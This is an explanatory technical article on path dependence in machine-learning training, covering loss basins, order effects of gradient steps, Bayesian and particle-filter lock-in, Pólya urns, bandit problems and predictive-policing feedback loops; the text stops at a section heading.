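# Path dependence in model training: how early data and early updates shape the final solution

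## What path dependence in training means

Training is path dependent when the final model depends on the course of training as well as on the data, architecture and objective. Two runs that share all three can still produce different models because the examples came in a different order or because of a small difference early in training. Path dependence affects whether another team can reproduce a training run, whether the results of a check made halfway through still hold for the finished model, and how strongly the earliest data shape the final model's behavior.

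### How a training run works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and returns an output, such as a guess at the digit. The architecture sets the form of the calculation, and the parameters then determine which output each input produces. The loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are on a set of examples, and the goal of training is to make it small.

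The basic method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little in that direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss on the current batch (the direction of steepest increase), and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole data set.

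A model's starting weights are random, and the order of the training examples usually is too. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so that another run with the same seed repeats them. Training noise is variation that arises during a run from batch order, random alterations to the training images, or the hardware. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training.

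Many training programs also store more than the parameters. With momentum, for example, each step follows a running average of past gradients, $v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how a run's history affects training, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) calculate that the weight of a past gradient halves in about 7 steps when $\beta$ is 0.9 and in about 69 when it is 0.99. Both are short compared with a run of many thousands of steps. They also point out that the next update depends only on the complete current state of the run (parameters, stored averages, place in the data order and so on). So an early batch can affect the finished model only through the changes it makes to that state, which every later step preserves, shrinks or enlarges.

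### Basins and loss barriers

For a model with one parameter, $w$, the loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has two valleys, with floors at $w=-1$ and $w=1$, and a hill of height 1 between them at $w=0$. Gradient descent with small steps goes downhill, so a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1 and a run that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Each valley is a basin, a connected region of low loss.

In this picture, the effect of a push depends on when it happens. A push of −0.2 when the run is at 0.1 carries it over the hill and into the other valley. The same push at 0.9 moves the run back to 0.7, and it still rolls down to 1.

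To find out whether two trained models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ lie in one basin or two, researchers blend their parameters in varying proportions and compute the loss of each blend. The loss barrier is the greatest rise along that straight line, above the value interpolated between the two models' own losses:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

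The barrier between the two valleys above is 1. Two models with no meaningful barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. The branching experiments on real networks use this property to test whether two models share a basin.

Larger toy models can have many solutions, and there too the starting point may determine which one training reaches. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies a small network with many zero-error solutions and argues that, without noise, training reaches the one nearest to the starting point in straight-line distance.

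### Different parameters, same behaviour

Models in different valleys can compute the same function. As a second toy example, let a model multiply its input by $u$ times $v$, so that $f(x)=uvx$, and let the task be to return the input unchanged. Any pair with $uv=1$ solves it. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ lie in different valleys, but they give the same output for every input.

For inputs whose squares average 1, the loss of this model is $(uv-1)^2$. Along the diagonal $u=v=w$, this is the two-valley curve from the previous example. A run that starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and a run that starts at $(-0.1,-0.1)$ ends at $(-1,-1)$. Halfway between these solutions is $(0,0)$, where the model outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. An early nudge can therefore send two runs to different basins with a high barrier between them, even though the finished models compute the same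 function.

The toy example also shows that the straight line between two solutions can pass through higher loss even when a zero-loss curve joins them. The pairs $(2, ½)$ and $(½, 2)$ both solve the task, and every point on the curve $uv=1$ between them has zero loss, but their midpoint, $(1.25, 1.25)$, has a loss of about 0.32. According to *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026), two groups of researchers reported in 2018 that curved low-loss paths also often join solutions that look separate in real networks.

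Full-sized networks have a lot of this redundancy. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a map $\phi$ on the parameters that leaves the function unchanged, so that $f_\theta(x)=f_{\phi(\theta)}(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $\theta$. The simplest example is reordering the units inside a layer, keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, and all of them behave the same way. Reordering preserves the function for any activation function (the non-linear step that each unit applies). Rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the same positive number, preserves it only for some activation functions, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. One of these is the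 common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

A barrier between two sets of raw parameters may therefore reflect little more than a different numbering of the units. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) starts from the earlier finding that, for two independently trained models, reordering units without changing behaviour can produce a low-loss straight path between them.

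Two models with equal accuracy can err on different examples. They can also agree on all the training data and on similar test data while following different rules. If every training image shows either a red circle or a blue square, a model can classify the images equally well by colour or by outline, and only an image such as a red square will show which rule it uses. A model's structural solution is the rule or internal mechanism it uses to solve its task. Test data of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution, so the red square is out-of-distribution. Anyone who reports that two runs "ended differently" therefore has to say whether the difference lies in the parameters, the internal representations, the answers to ordinary test questions, or the answers to questions that separate rival rules.

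### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of path dependence often run together three claims:

1. Small changes make runs diverge.
2. The content or order of the early data caused the difference.
3. Later training cannot reverse it.

Researchers can test for divergence by copying a run at some step, making one tiny change to the copy, training both on the same batches in the same order and comparing the results. A second, unchanged copy shows how far hardware noise alone drives runs apart. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report that even extremely small perturbations reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that the effect diminished rapidly as training went on. They measured divergence by distance between parameters, loss barrier and similarity of internal activations, and repeated the first two measurements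 after matching up the units of the two networks. This sensitivity does not show that the data in particular is responsible, because if any small change can make runs diverge, changing a training example is only one of many ways to do it.

Testing whether early data shape the final solution requires two groups of runs, matched seed by seed, that differ only in what they saw early in training. The difference between the groups must exceed the difference that a new seed or a trivial perturbation produces within a group. If the claim is that *early* data matter especially, the same change must also have a weaker effect later in training. A critical period is a stretch of training in which a temporary change has a lasting effect that it lacks at other times. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a general design for isolating one cause. The experimenter saves the complete state at a chosen step, copies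 it into two branches, alters exactly one thing in one branch, holds all else equal for a set number of steps, then trains both branches to the end and repeats the procedure over many seeds.

Mutlu, in a single-author preprint, comes close to this design. Each pair of small image networks began with identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9, the other did the reverse, and both then received the same stream of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal representations still differed by 0.139 on a score where 0 means agreement, and they disagreed on about 3% of test images. The networks in each pair differed only in the order of the first two phases, so the order did make a difference. However, Mutlu's controls (rotated digits, a different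 activation function, and new classifiers on top of the frozen networks) don't test whether a small, arbitrary change would have set them as far apart. The last control does hint at an effect specific to the order. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the new classifiers did 0.58 points better on average on top of the networks that had started with 0 to 4. With 500 examples, the advantage was 0.09 points.

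Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to establish, because experiments can only run for a limited time. Evidence for it would be a difference that stops shrinking as common training gets longer. This should hold even when later data permit or favour the other outcome, and under more than one reasonable way of training. Mutlu extended the common phase for five pairs from 10,000 to 50,000 updates and found a representation score of 0.190, compared with 0.153 at 10,000. He claims only that the difference persisted over that period.

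A claim that later training cannot reverse an early effect is incomplete unless it specifies the later training, because an effect that persists under one training method can nearly disappear under another. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varies the scale of an image classifier's random starting weights without manipulating the data. Under SGD with a low learning rate, every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on the starting scale. Lengthening the run from 300 epochs to 5,000 barely changed the spread. A tenfold higher learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights cut it from 26.5 points to 0.3.

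### Hebbar and Hubinger's two extremes

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training, including the learning dynamics. They wrote with AI alignment in mind, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. They used the term broadly enough to include differences between two laboratories that follow roughly the same approach but implement every detail differently.

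They describe two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on which circuits (groups of connected units that carry out one part of the task) a network forms early. These circuits vary from run to run, and training never deletes them. The model's high-level properties stay roughly constant through the late phases, so inspecting the model midway through training shows what they will be at the end. To judge which of two final models is more likely, one has to consider the order in which the network learns things, because comparing properties such as simplicity is not enough. With minimum path dependence, different runs produce similar models, and the order of learning makes no difference. High-level properties often change drastically late in training, as new, more efficient circuits replace earlier ones.

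Their diagrams show that high and low path dependence can look alike for part of training. In one diagram, feature A leads to C and feature B leads to D, and C and D exclude each other, so an early intervention decides the result. Another diagram has the same fork, but a component E emerges near the end and destroys whichever of C or D has formed. Someone who looked only as far as the fork would conclude that both cases are path dependent, which is a problem for mid-training checks.

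Hebbar and Hubinger acknowledge that they group these properties together on an unproven guess that they are related. They focus on how well the middle of a run predicts its end (consistency over time) and how well one run predicts another with slightly different settings (consistency between runs). A single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that one consistency falls as the other rises, but they leave open whether this happens. Both would be high if every run learned the same feature in its first steps and kept it, and both would be low if each run reorganised itself repeatedly and reached a different solution. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda suggested investigating this with a Stanford group's release of five runs of two sizes of the language model GPT-2, which had different seeds and 600 checkpoints, enough to compare models both across runs and across time.

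*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* asked whether we live in a "world" of high or low path dependence. In the comments, Robert Kirk doubted that one answer would hold for most training processes. He thought it more precise to ascribe path dependence to a particular process, which people could then choose or alter, and Hubinger agreed. Later results from Das and colleagues fit Kirk's view well. On the same network and data, replacing SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, cut the spread from 26.5 points to 4.3. Kirk also noted that one clear difference between two models is enough to show that a process is path-dependent, while showing that it isn't requires the models to be equivalent on practically all inputs.

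In another exchange under the post, two commenters disagreed about which training routes count. One expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures. The other replied with an experiment on a small network and toy data, which penalised the weights for about the first 100 steps and then removed the penalty. The resulting decision boundary lasted at least 5,000 further steps. The first commenter accepted that a deliberate push could do this but would not call it path dependence if ordinary random runs all end in the same place. Both positions are coherent, so a claim of path dependence should state which routes it covers. Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, uses the narrower sense, in which different seeds and initialisations affect final performance and behaviour.

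### Lock-in and other unsettled terms

Other work uses "path dependence" even more loosely. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) applies the term to a single recorded run, where it means that the effect of a given parameter change shifts as the parameters move. The paper explicitly does not compare alternative paths. The meaning of "lock-in" varies as much. *Confidence Freeze* (2026), a study of human learners, uses it for a reversible state in which early success makes people slow to respond to contrary evidence.

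"Evidential lock-in" has no settled technical definition. The nearest formal relative is the locking sequence, which *Normal Forms for (Semantically) Witness-Based Learners in Inductive Inference* (2020) traces to Blum and Blum in 1975. In that theory, a learner reads examples from an unknown language and guesses its rule. A locking sequence is a finite run of examples after which the learner holds the correct guess and never changes it, whatever further examples from the language it reads. The worry about early training data is that a model might instead settle on something incorrect. Here, "lock-in" means that an early outcome persists even though later data would allow, or even favour, another.

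## How learners that update one example at a time become fixed on early evidence

A learner can take in examples one at a time and still reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on their order. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has this property. After observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$P(h\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid h)$$

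Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any evidence, and the result is the posterior. Each observation contributes one factor, its probability under $h$. A learner can multiply in the factors one at a time, using the posterior after one observation as the prior for the next, and the product is the same in any order. This form of the rule assumes the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Order is also irrelevant under a weaker condition, exchangeability, which requires every reordering of the same observations to be equally probable under each hypothesis. Exchangeability fails if the world changes over time, and then even an ideal learner should treat old and recent evidence differently.

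Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 under hypothesis A and 0.3 under hypothesis B, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. The first three tosses are tails and the next 17 are heads. Each tail multiplies the odds of A against B by 3/7, and each head by 7/3. After the three tails, the posterior probability of A is 0.027/(0.027 + 0.343), or about 0.073. After all 20 tosses, the odds are $(7/3)^{14}$, about 142,000 to 1 in favour of A, and they would be the same if the tails had come last.

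Lock-in therefore requires some cause besides learning from one example at a time. The learner may be able to keep too few hypotheses, it may reinforce whatever is already common, or its choices may determine what it sees next.

### Too little memory for hypotheses

Exact updating needs a probability for every hypothesis, and there can be a great many. For example, there are 115,975 ways to sort just ten objects into groups (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010, *Rational approximations to rational models*). A particle filter instead keeps a limited number of hypotheses, called particles. After each observation, it weights each particle by the probability it gave that observation. It then resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to the weights, so hypotheses that predict well multiply and the others tend to disappear.

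In the coin example, suppose the learner replaces the exact posterior after the three tails with ten particles drawn from it. Each particle is B with probability 0.927, so all ten are B with probability $0.927^{10}$, or about 0.47. In that case, the 17 heads can't bring A back unless the learner has a way to propose new hypotheses, because resampling copies of B gives only more copies of B.

Repeated resampling can also eliminate a hypothesis when the new observations carry no information. If one of ten particles is A, A disappears in the next resampling with probability 0.35, and within two resamplings with probability 0.51. Each run drifts towards one hypothesis, although A's average share over many runs stays at 10% because it spreads by chance in some of them.

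Levy, Reali and Griffiths (2008), in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, used this drift to explain why some misreadings are harder to correct when the sentence is longer. In "Tom heard the gossip wasn't true", a reader may take "the gossip" to be what Tom heard until the verb shows that it begins a new clause. Earlier studies had found that people recover less easily from "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true", although the extra words do little to settle which reading is right. The paper's parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, keeps its candidate structures as particles and resamples after every word, so each extra word gives it another chance to lose the less likely reading.

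The parser also fails where people often do. For "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", 83% of filters with 20 particles still had a workable structure at "kitchen", but only 17% had one after "tripped".

To compare the parser with people, Levy and colleagues asked 32 native English speakers to rate how hard sentences were to understand. Ambiguity and length each made sentences harder. The drift account also predicts that length should add more difficulty when a sentence is ambiguous. This interaction was significant for sentences like the one about Tom. For a second type ("While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods"), it was significant across participants but not across sentences.

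A rival explanation does not require a memory limit. Objects in English tend to be longer than subjects, so a long phrase is weak evidence for the wrong reading and would mislead an exact learner too. Levy and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the effect of length was quite strong in some experiments. Their mechanism would also work where length is a neutral cue.

### Learners that keep one best hypothesis

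A learner with the smallest memory keeps only one hypothesis. Sanborn and colleagues studied this case in a model of category learning by the psychologist John Anderson, in which the learner sorts objects into clusters and uses the clusters to predict labels and features. The exact version of the model does not depend on the order of the objects. But Anderson's practical algorithm puts each new object in the most probable cluster, given the earlier assignments, and never changes that assignment. A particle filter with one particle works the same way, except that it picks the cluster at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

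Anderson and Matessa tested how the order of objects affected the way 40 people grouped them. The participants saw 16 objects, and the first eight emphasised either the first two or the last two of the objects' features. Everyone then received the full set on paper and divided it into two groups of eight. Twenty-five people (62.5%) split the objects along a feature that their order had emphasised. When Sanborn and colleagues simulated the same task, Anderson's algorithm always split the objects this way, the one-particle filter did so 63% of the time, and a 100-particle filter did so 52% of the time.

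The one-particle filter matches people closely, but the sample is small. The researchers matched each simulated result to the nearest of four single-feature splits, two of which fitted the order, so a model with no order effect would score 50%. If people also had a 50% chance of choosing an emphasised feature, 25 or more out of 40 would do so about 8% of the time. The experiment is good evidence against Anderson's algorithm as an account of people, but it barely distinguishes a filter with one particle from a filter with 100.

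A second comparison shows that random choice can help a learner recover from an early mistake. In experiments that Smith and Minda published in 1998, people learned two categories, each with an outlier that looked like a member of the other. They tended to misclassify the outliers at first but improved as the items were repeated. Under Anderson's algorithm, the cluster that an outlier first joined perfectly predicted where it went later, in samples of 100 simulated runs, because each copy made its cluster a better match for the next. The one-particle filter sometimes placed a later copy in a new cluster, and the rest then joined it. Its answers became correct even though the original assignment stayed fixed.

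*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) models people as keeping a single hypothesis while they learn about cause and effect. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams (sets of arrows from causes to effects, without loops), and five allow 29,281. The paper reanalyses a 2015 experiment in which 139 people switched the parts of three-part devices on or off and reported their best guess at the connections after each test. Their guesses tended to stay the same or similar while the best-supported diagram changed. When people revised a guess, they favoured the latest evidence and neglected earlier evidence.

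Bramley and colleagues' model stores one diagram and the evidence gathered since that diagram last changed. After each test, it re-evaluates a few arrows, one at a time, while holding the rest fixed. If the diagram changes, the model discards the stored evidence, which then affects the next search only through the diagram it starts from. A version that accepts only improvements, known as hill climbing, can get stuck on a diagram that is better than all similar ones but worse than some very different one.

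In simulations of the 2015 experiment, this learner came closest to people's final accuracy. It also reproduced how much people revised their answers from one guess to the next, but so did two rival models. The stickiness is therefore real, but it doesn't show which mechanism produces it, and it is weaker than lock-in because these people did change their minds.

### What a larger or more flexible memory costs

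The simplest remedy is to keep more particles. With 100 particles instead of ten, the chance that all of them are B after the three tails falls from 0.47 to about 0.0005, but this takes ten times the memory and computation. Adding particles helps less in harder problems. The parser succeeded more often with more particles, but ambiguous sentences and long sentences remained harder to parse.

Resampling less often also slows the drift. Levy and colleagues suggest resampling only when the weights have become very unequal, though this uses memory on particles with little weight.

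The more thorough remedy is to let the learner propose hypotheses that it no longer holds. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods make random changes to a hypothesis and accept or reject each change according to its probability given the data. For the coin, the learner could propose A after the 20th toss and adopt it at once, provided it had kept a count of heads and tails. In richer problems there may be no such short summary, so the learner has to store the data and go through them again. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) describe a "win-stay, lose-sample" strategy, in which a learner keeps one hypothesis until an observation surprises it, then draws a new one from the full posterior. This avoids lock-in, but Bramley and colleagues object that the learner must still store all the past evidence. Their own model needs less storage, but a short search leaves it too close to its old belief,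 while a long one fits the recent data at the expense of the older data it has discarded.

### Reinforcement and the Pólya urn

A learner can also become fixed on early evidence through a process that makes common outcomes more common. The standard model is the Pólya urn, which starts with some red and some black balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

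If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of drawing red after $r$ reds in $n$ draws is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. The share of red balls always settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With other starting numbers $n_r$ and $n_b$, the final share follows a beta distribution with those numbers as its parameters. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) takes this result from earlier work on urns.

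The first draws have the most influence. A red ball on the first draw raises the share of red from 0.5 to 0.67, while a red ball drawn from an urn with 50 of each colour raises it only to 0.505. If the first draw is red, more than half of the balls end up red in 75% of runs. If the first three draws are red, this happens in 94% of runs.

The same formula, $(r+1)/(n+2)$, is also the exact Bayesian probability that the next toss lands heads after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses, for a learner who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. So the update rule alone doesn't fix the learner on early evidence. The coin's bias doesn't depend on what the learner believes, and the learner's estimate approaches it as the tosses accumulate. If the learner generated its observations from its current beliefs, it would behave like the urn and become steadily more certain of a value that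 came from chance.

In a Pólya urn, any final share is possible. Stronger feedback can lead to a single winner. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows this for markets in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Random events there can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the efficient one. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), points out that small events do not always average out.

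In a simple version of this process, half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 units of value, the other half prefer B by 10 units, and every sale adds one unit to the value of the technology sold. Buyers arrive in random order. At first everyone buys their favourite, so the lead of one technology over the other rises and falls at random. Once A leads by 11 sales, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. The same happens to A if B gets 11 sales ahead. One technology reaches this lead after 121 buyers on average, and which one does so depends only on the order in which buyers arrive.

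Arthur also concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such an outcome. In the simple version, the subsidy needed to bring B back grows with every sale. It is just over 1 unit per sale when A leads by 11, and more than 90 when A leads by 100.

Early draws don't determine the urn's long-run composition if the colour of some new balls is chosen independently of what the urn contains. For example, if a fair coin decides the colour of the new ball on a tenth of all steps, the share of red tends to one half whatever the first draws were. However, the influence of the early draws fades slowly. Their average effect shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.1}$, where $n$ is the number of balls, so the urn must grow about a thousandfold to halve it.

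### Choices that decide what the learner sees

An exact Bayesian learner with unlimited memory can still get stuck if it has to act to learn. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analysed a seller who can charge one of two prices, doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each, and learns about a price only by charging it. He showed that even a seller who follows the policy that maximises expected discounted profit may never find out which price is better, a result economists call incomplete learning.

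The coin from the earlier example can serve as a small bandit problem. At each step the learner may either toss the coin and win 1 if it lands heads, or take a sure 0.5. Each step of delay makes a payoff worth 5% less. Tossing earns more on average than the sure 0.5 only if A is true. The best policy is to keep tossing until tails lead heads by three, then take the sure 0.5 forever.

If the first three tosses are tails, the learner stops tossing. It gives A a probability of 0.073 and expects 0.33 from a toss, so it takes the 0.5 instead. It then sees no more tosses, so its belief stays at 0.073 and it never gets the 17 heads that would have raised it. If the coin really is A, the chance that tails ever lead by three is $(3/7)^3$, so about 8% of learners with a favourable coin abandon it permanently without making any mistake in updating or choosing.

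Forced exploration prevents the learner from getting stuck. If it has to toss on one step in 20, whatever it believes, evidence keeps arriving and its belief eventually becomes correct. When the coin is B, each forced toss loses 0.2 on average, or 0.01 per step for as long as the rule applies. Spacing the tosses increasingly far apart reduces the loss but delays the correction. Because stopping was already the best policy, any rule that forces more tosses lowers the learner's expected payoff at that point.

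In predictive policing, past crime records influence where police go, and so which crimes they record next. Ensign and colleagues model one officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that area's colour goes into the urn. The area the officer doesn't visit adds nothing to the record.

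If both areas have the same crime rate, the model is a Pólya urn that runs more slowly, because many visits discover no crime. The long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If the rates differ, the limit is no longer random. With rates of 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the second area's share of patrols tends to 100%, although the correct share is about 52%.

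A runaway loop that always ends in the same place is a systematic error, not an example of path dependence. Over any realistic period, though, history still affects the result, because at the average growth rates in this model, two areas that start with equal counts reach a ratio of two to one only after the counts have grown about a thousandfold.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. These used larger differences between areas and let old incidents drop out of the record. The busiest area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second busiest, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol there. When the record also included crimes that residents reported, the error shrank but didn't disappear.

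Their correction filters the data before they enter the urn. After a discovery, the program draws a second ball and records the incident only if this ball has the other area's colour. The chance of adding a ball for area A, with crime rate $\lambda_A$ and $n_A$ of the $n$ balls, is then

$$\frac{n_A}{n}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{n}$$

and the chance for B is the same with $\lambda_B$ in place of $\lambda_A$. The current counts cancel when one divides the two, so new incidents enter in the ratio of the true crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares. The same filter also repaired simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions remained noisy.

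The filter discards 82% of all discoveries if 90% of visits go to one area and the crime rates are equal. An alternative is to keep every incident and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a visit, but a few incidents in a seldom visited area then have a very large influence on the estimate. Both methods also assume that discovered and reported crime track the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail where they don't. Reweighting also can't help with an area that officers never visit.

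### What remains when the data set is fixed

When a network trains on a fixed data set in an order chosen beforehand, its outputs don't affect which examples come next. This rules out the bandit's trap, the policing loop, and any other feedback through the data. Such feedback returns if developers train a model on its own outputs or let it select its examples. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions and can overfit its early experience.

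Neural network training has a similar memory limit. A training run carries forward one set of parameters, without a list of alternatives or their probabilities, much like the learner that edits a single causal diagram. Two differences make recovery easier. Training never permanently rules out a solution, so later gradients can in principle move the parameters back towards one they have left, unless a loss barrier prevents it. The network also sees the early examples again, along with all the others, when it trains for several epochs.

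Reinforcement can also occur inside the network. If the toy model $f(x)=uvx$ from the previous section has two pairs of weights instead of one, its output is $(u_1v_1+u_2v_2)x$. The gradient for $u_1$ is proportional to $v_1$, so each pair grows in proportion to its current size. If the first pair starts at $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the second at $(0.1, 0.1)$, gradient descent with small steps preserves the two-to-one ratio between their weights. The first pair ends up supplying 80% of the output and the second 20%, though any other division would fit the data equally well.

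In training on a fixed data set, the order of gradient steps can also change the result, because each gradient depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced. Exact Bayesian updating avoids this because it multiplies factors that are the same in any order.

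## Why the order of gradient steps changes the trained model

For small steps, a short calculation shows how much the order of two batches matters.

### Swapping two steps

Suppose a run starts at parameters $\theta$ and trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate $\eta$. Let $\nabla L_A$ be the gradient of A's loss at $\theta$, and let $H_A$ be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The step on A leads to $\theta-\eta\nabla L_A$. At that point the gradient of B's loss is approximately $\nabla L_B-\eta H_B\nabla L_A$, so after both steps the run is at

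$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta-\eta\nabla L_A-\eta\nabla L_B+\eta^2H_B\nabla L_A$$

The reverse order gives the same expression with $H_A\nabla L_B$ in the last term. The two end points therefore differ by

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_B\nabla L_A-H_A\nabla L_B)$$

These formulas leave out terms in $\eta^3$ and above. The terms in $\eta$ are the same for both orders and cancel, so swapping two small steps changes the result only by terms of order $\eta^2$. Swapping has no effect if the two batches' losses depend on separate parameters, because each step then leaves the other batch's gradient unchanged.

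Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and the loss is $\tfrac12w^2$ on A and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on B. A step on A moves $w$ towards 0, and a step on B moves it towards 1. Both second derivatives are 1, and the final values of $w$ under the two orders differ by $\eta^2$ wherever the run starts. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at 0, the run ends at 0.1 if B comes last and at 0.09 if A comes last.

### When the difference shrinks and when it grows

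In this example the later batch has more influence, and the influence of the starting point fades quickly. If the program repeats the pair A, B, each repetition multiplies the effect of the starting point by 0.81, and the value of $w$ at the end of each pair settles at about 0.526. If it repeats B, A instead, the value settles at about 0.474. The gap of 0.05 falls to 0.005 if $\eta$ is 0.01, and as $\eta$ approaches zero, both values approach 0.5, the minimum of the combined loss.

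The order of gradient steps stops affecting the final model when the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and the learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough for the run to reach that minimum. If the bottom of the bowl is flat, order can still matter because runs can stop at different points on it.

The earlier batch has more influence where the loss curves downwards, as at the top of a hill. With one parameter and second derivative $h$, a small displacement $\delta$ from the earlier batch becomes $(1-\eta h)\delta$ after the next step. It therefore grows on a hilltop, where $h$ is negative, and shrinks in a valley, where $h$ is positive.

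The order of two gradient steps can determine which basin a run ends in, as the two-valley loss $(w^2-1)^2$ shows. Suppose batch A has the loss $(w^2-1)^2+w$ and batch B has $(w^2-1)^2-w$, which average to the two-valley loss, and the run starts on the hilltop at $w=0$ with $\eta=0.01$. A's step moves $w$ to −0.01, and B's step then moves it to −0.0004. In the reverse order, $w$ ends at +0.0004. If the program then trains on both batches together, the first run goes to −1 and the second to 1. Had the run started at 0.1, the two orders would have given values of $w$ less than 0.001 apart, and both would have led to 1. A single swap can therefore change the basin only when the run is very close to the line dividing the basins.

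### A whole epoch

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to an epoch of $m$ batches, each used once. If $L$ is the average of the batch losses, the run ends the epoch at

$$\theta_m=\theta_0-m\eta\nabla L+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}H_j\nabla L_k+O(m^3\eta^3)$$

where batch $k$ comes before batch $j$ in the double sum. Only that sum and the smaller terms after it depend on the order. To first order, every order gives the same result as one large step on the whole data set. This would not hold if the program drew each batch at random from the full data set, because some examples would then appear twice in an epoch and others not at all, and two runs would already differ at first order.

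The double sum also explains why sorting the data can have a much larger effect than shuffling it. Suppose an epoch consists of 100 steps on A and 100 on B, which makes 10,000 pairs of an A step and a B step. If all the A steps come first, A precedes B in every pair, which is 5,000 pairs away from an even split. A random shuffle is typically only about 400 pairs away, so its result is about 8% as far from the average result as that of the sorted order.

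Smaller steps do not remove the effect of sorting if the run takes proportionally more steps. Halving $\eta$ and doubling the number of steps makes the contribution of each pair of steps a quarter as large, but there are four times as many pairs.

Smith and colleagues then averaged over all possible orders. The average run stays close to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a modified loss:

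$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k}\lVert\nabla L_k\rVert^2$$

They call the added term an implicit regulariser because it acts like a penalty but isn't written into the objective. It penalises parameter values where individual batches have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel in the average, and it is stronger at higher learning rates. If a model can fit every training example, all batch gradients are zero at every perfect solution, and so is the penalty. The penalty can still affect which of these solutions the run reaches, because it changes the path.

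This result describes the average over orders, but a single run differs from that average by an amount also of order $\eta^2$. Smith and colleagues point out that going through the batches in reverse every second epoch cancels this difference to second order. In the one-parameter example with $\eta=0.1$, the sequences ABAB and BABA lead to parameter values 0.018 apart, while ABBA and BAAB lead to values 0.002 apart.

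To test the regulariser, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At a low learning rate, adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy. The best penalty strength was $2^{-6}$, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the theory predicts.

The derivation is less secure than this agreement suggests because it assumes that $m\eta$ is small, which Smith and colleagues describe as an extreme approximation. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of $2^{-6}$, $m\eta$ is about 24. The formula shows how order enters the calculation, but at practical settings it can't predict which model a given order will produce.

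### How the optimiser stores history

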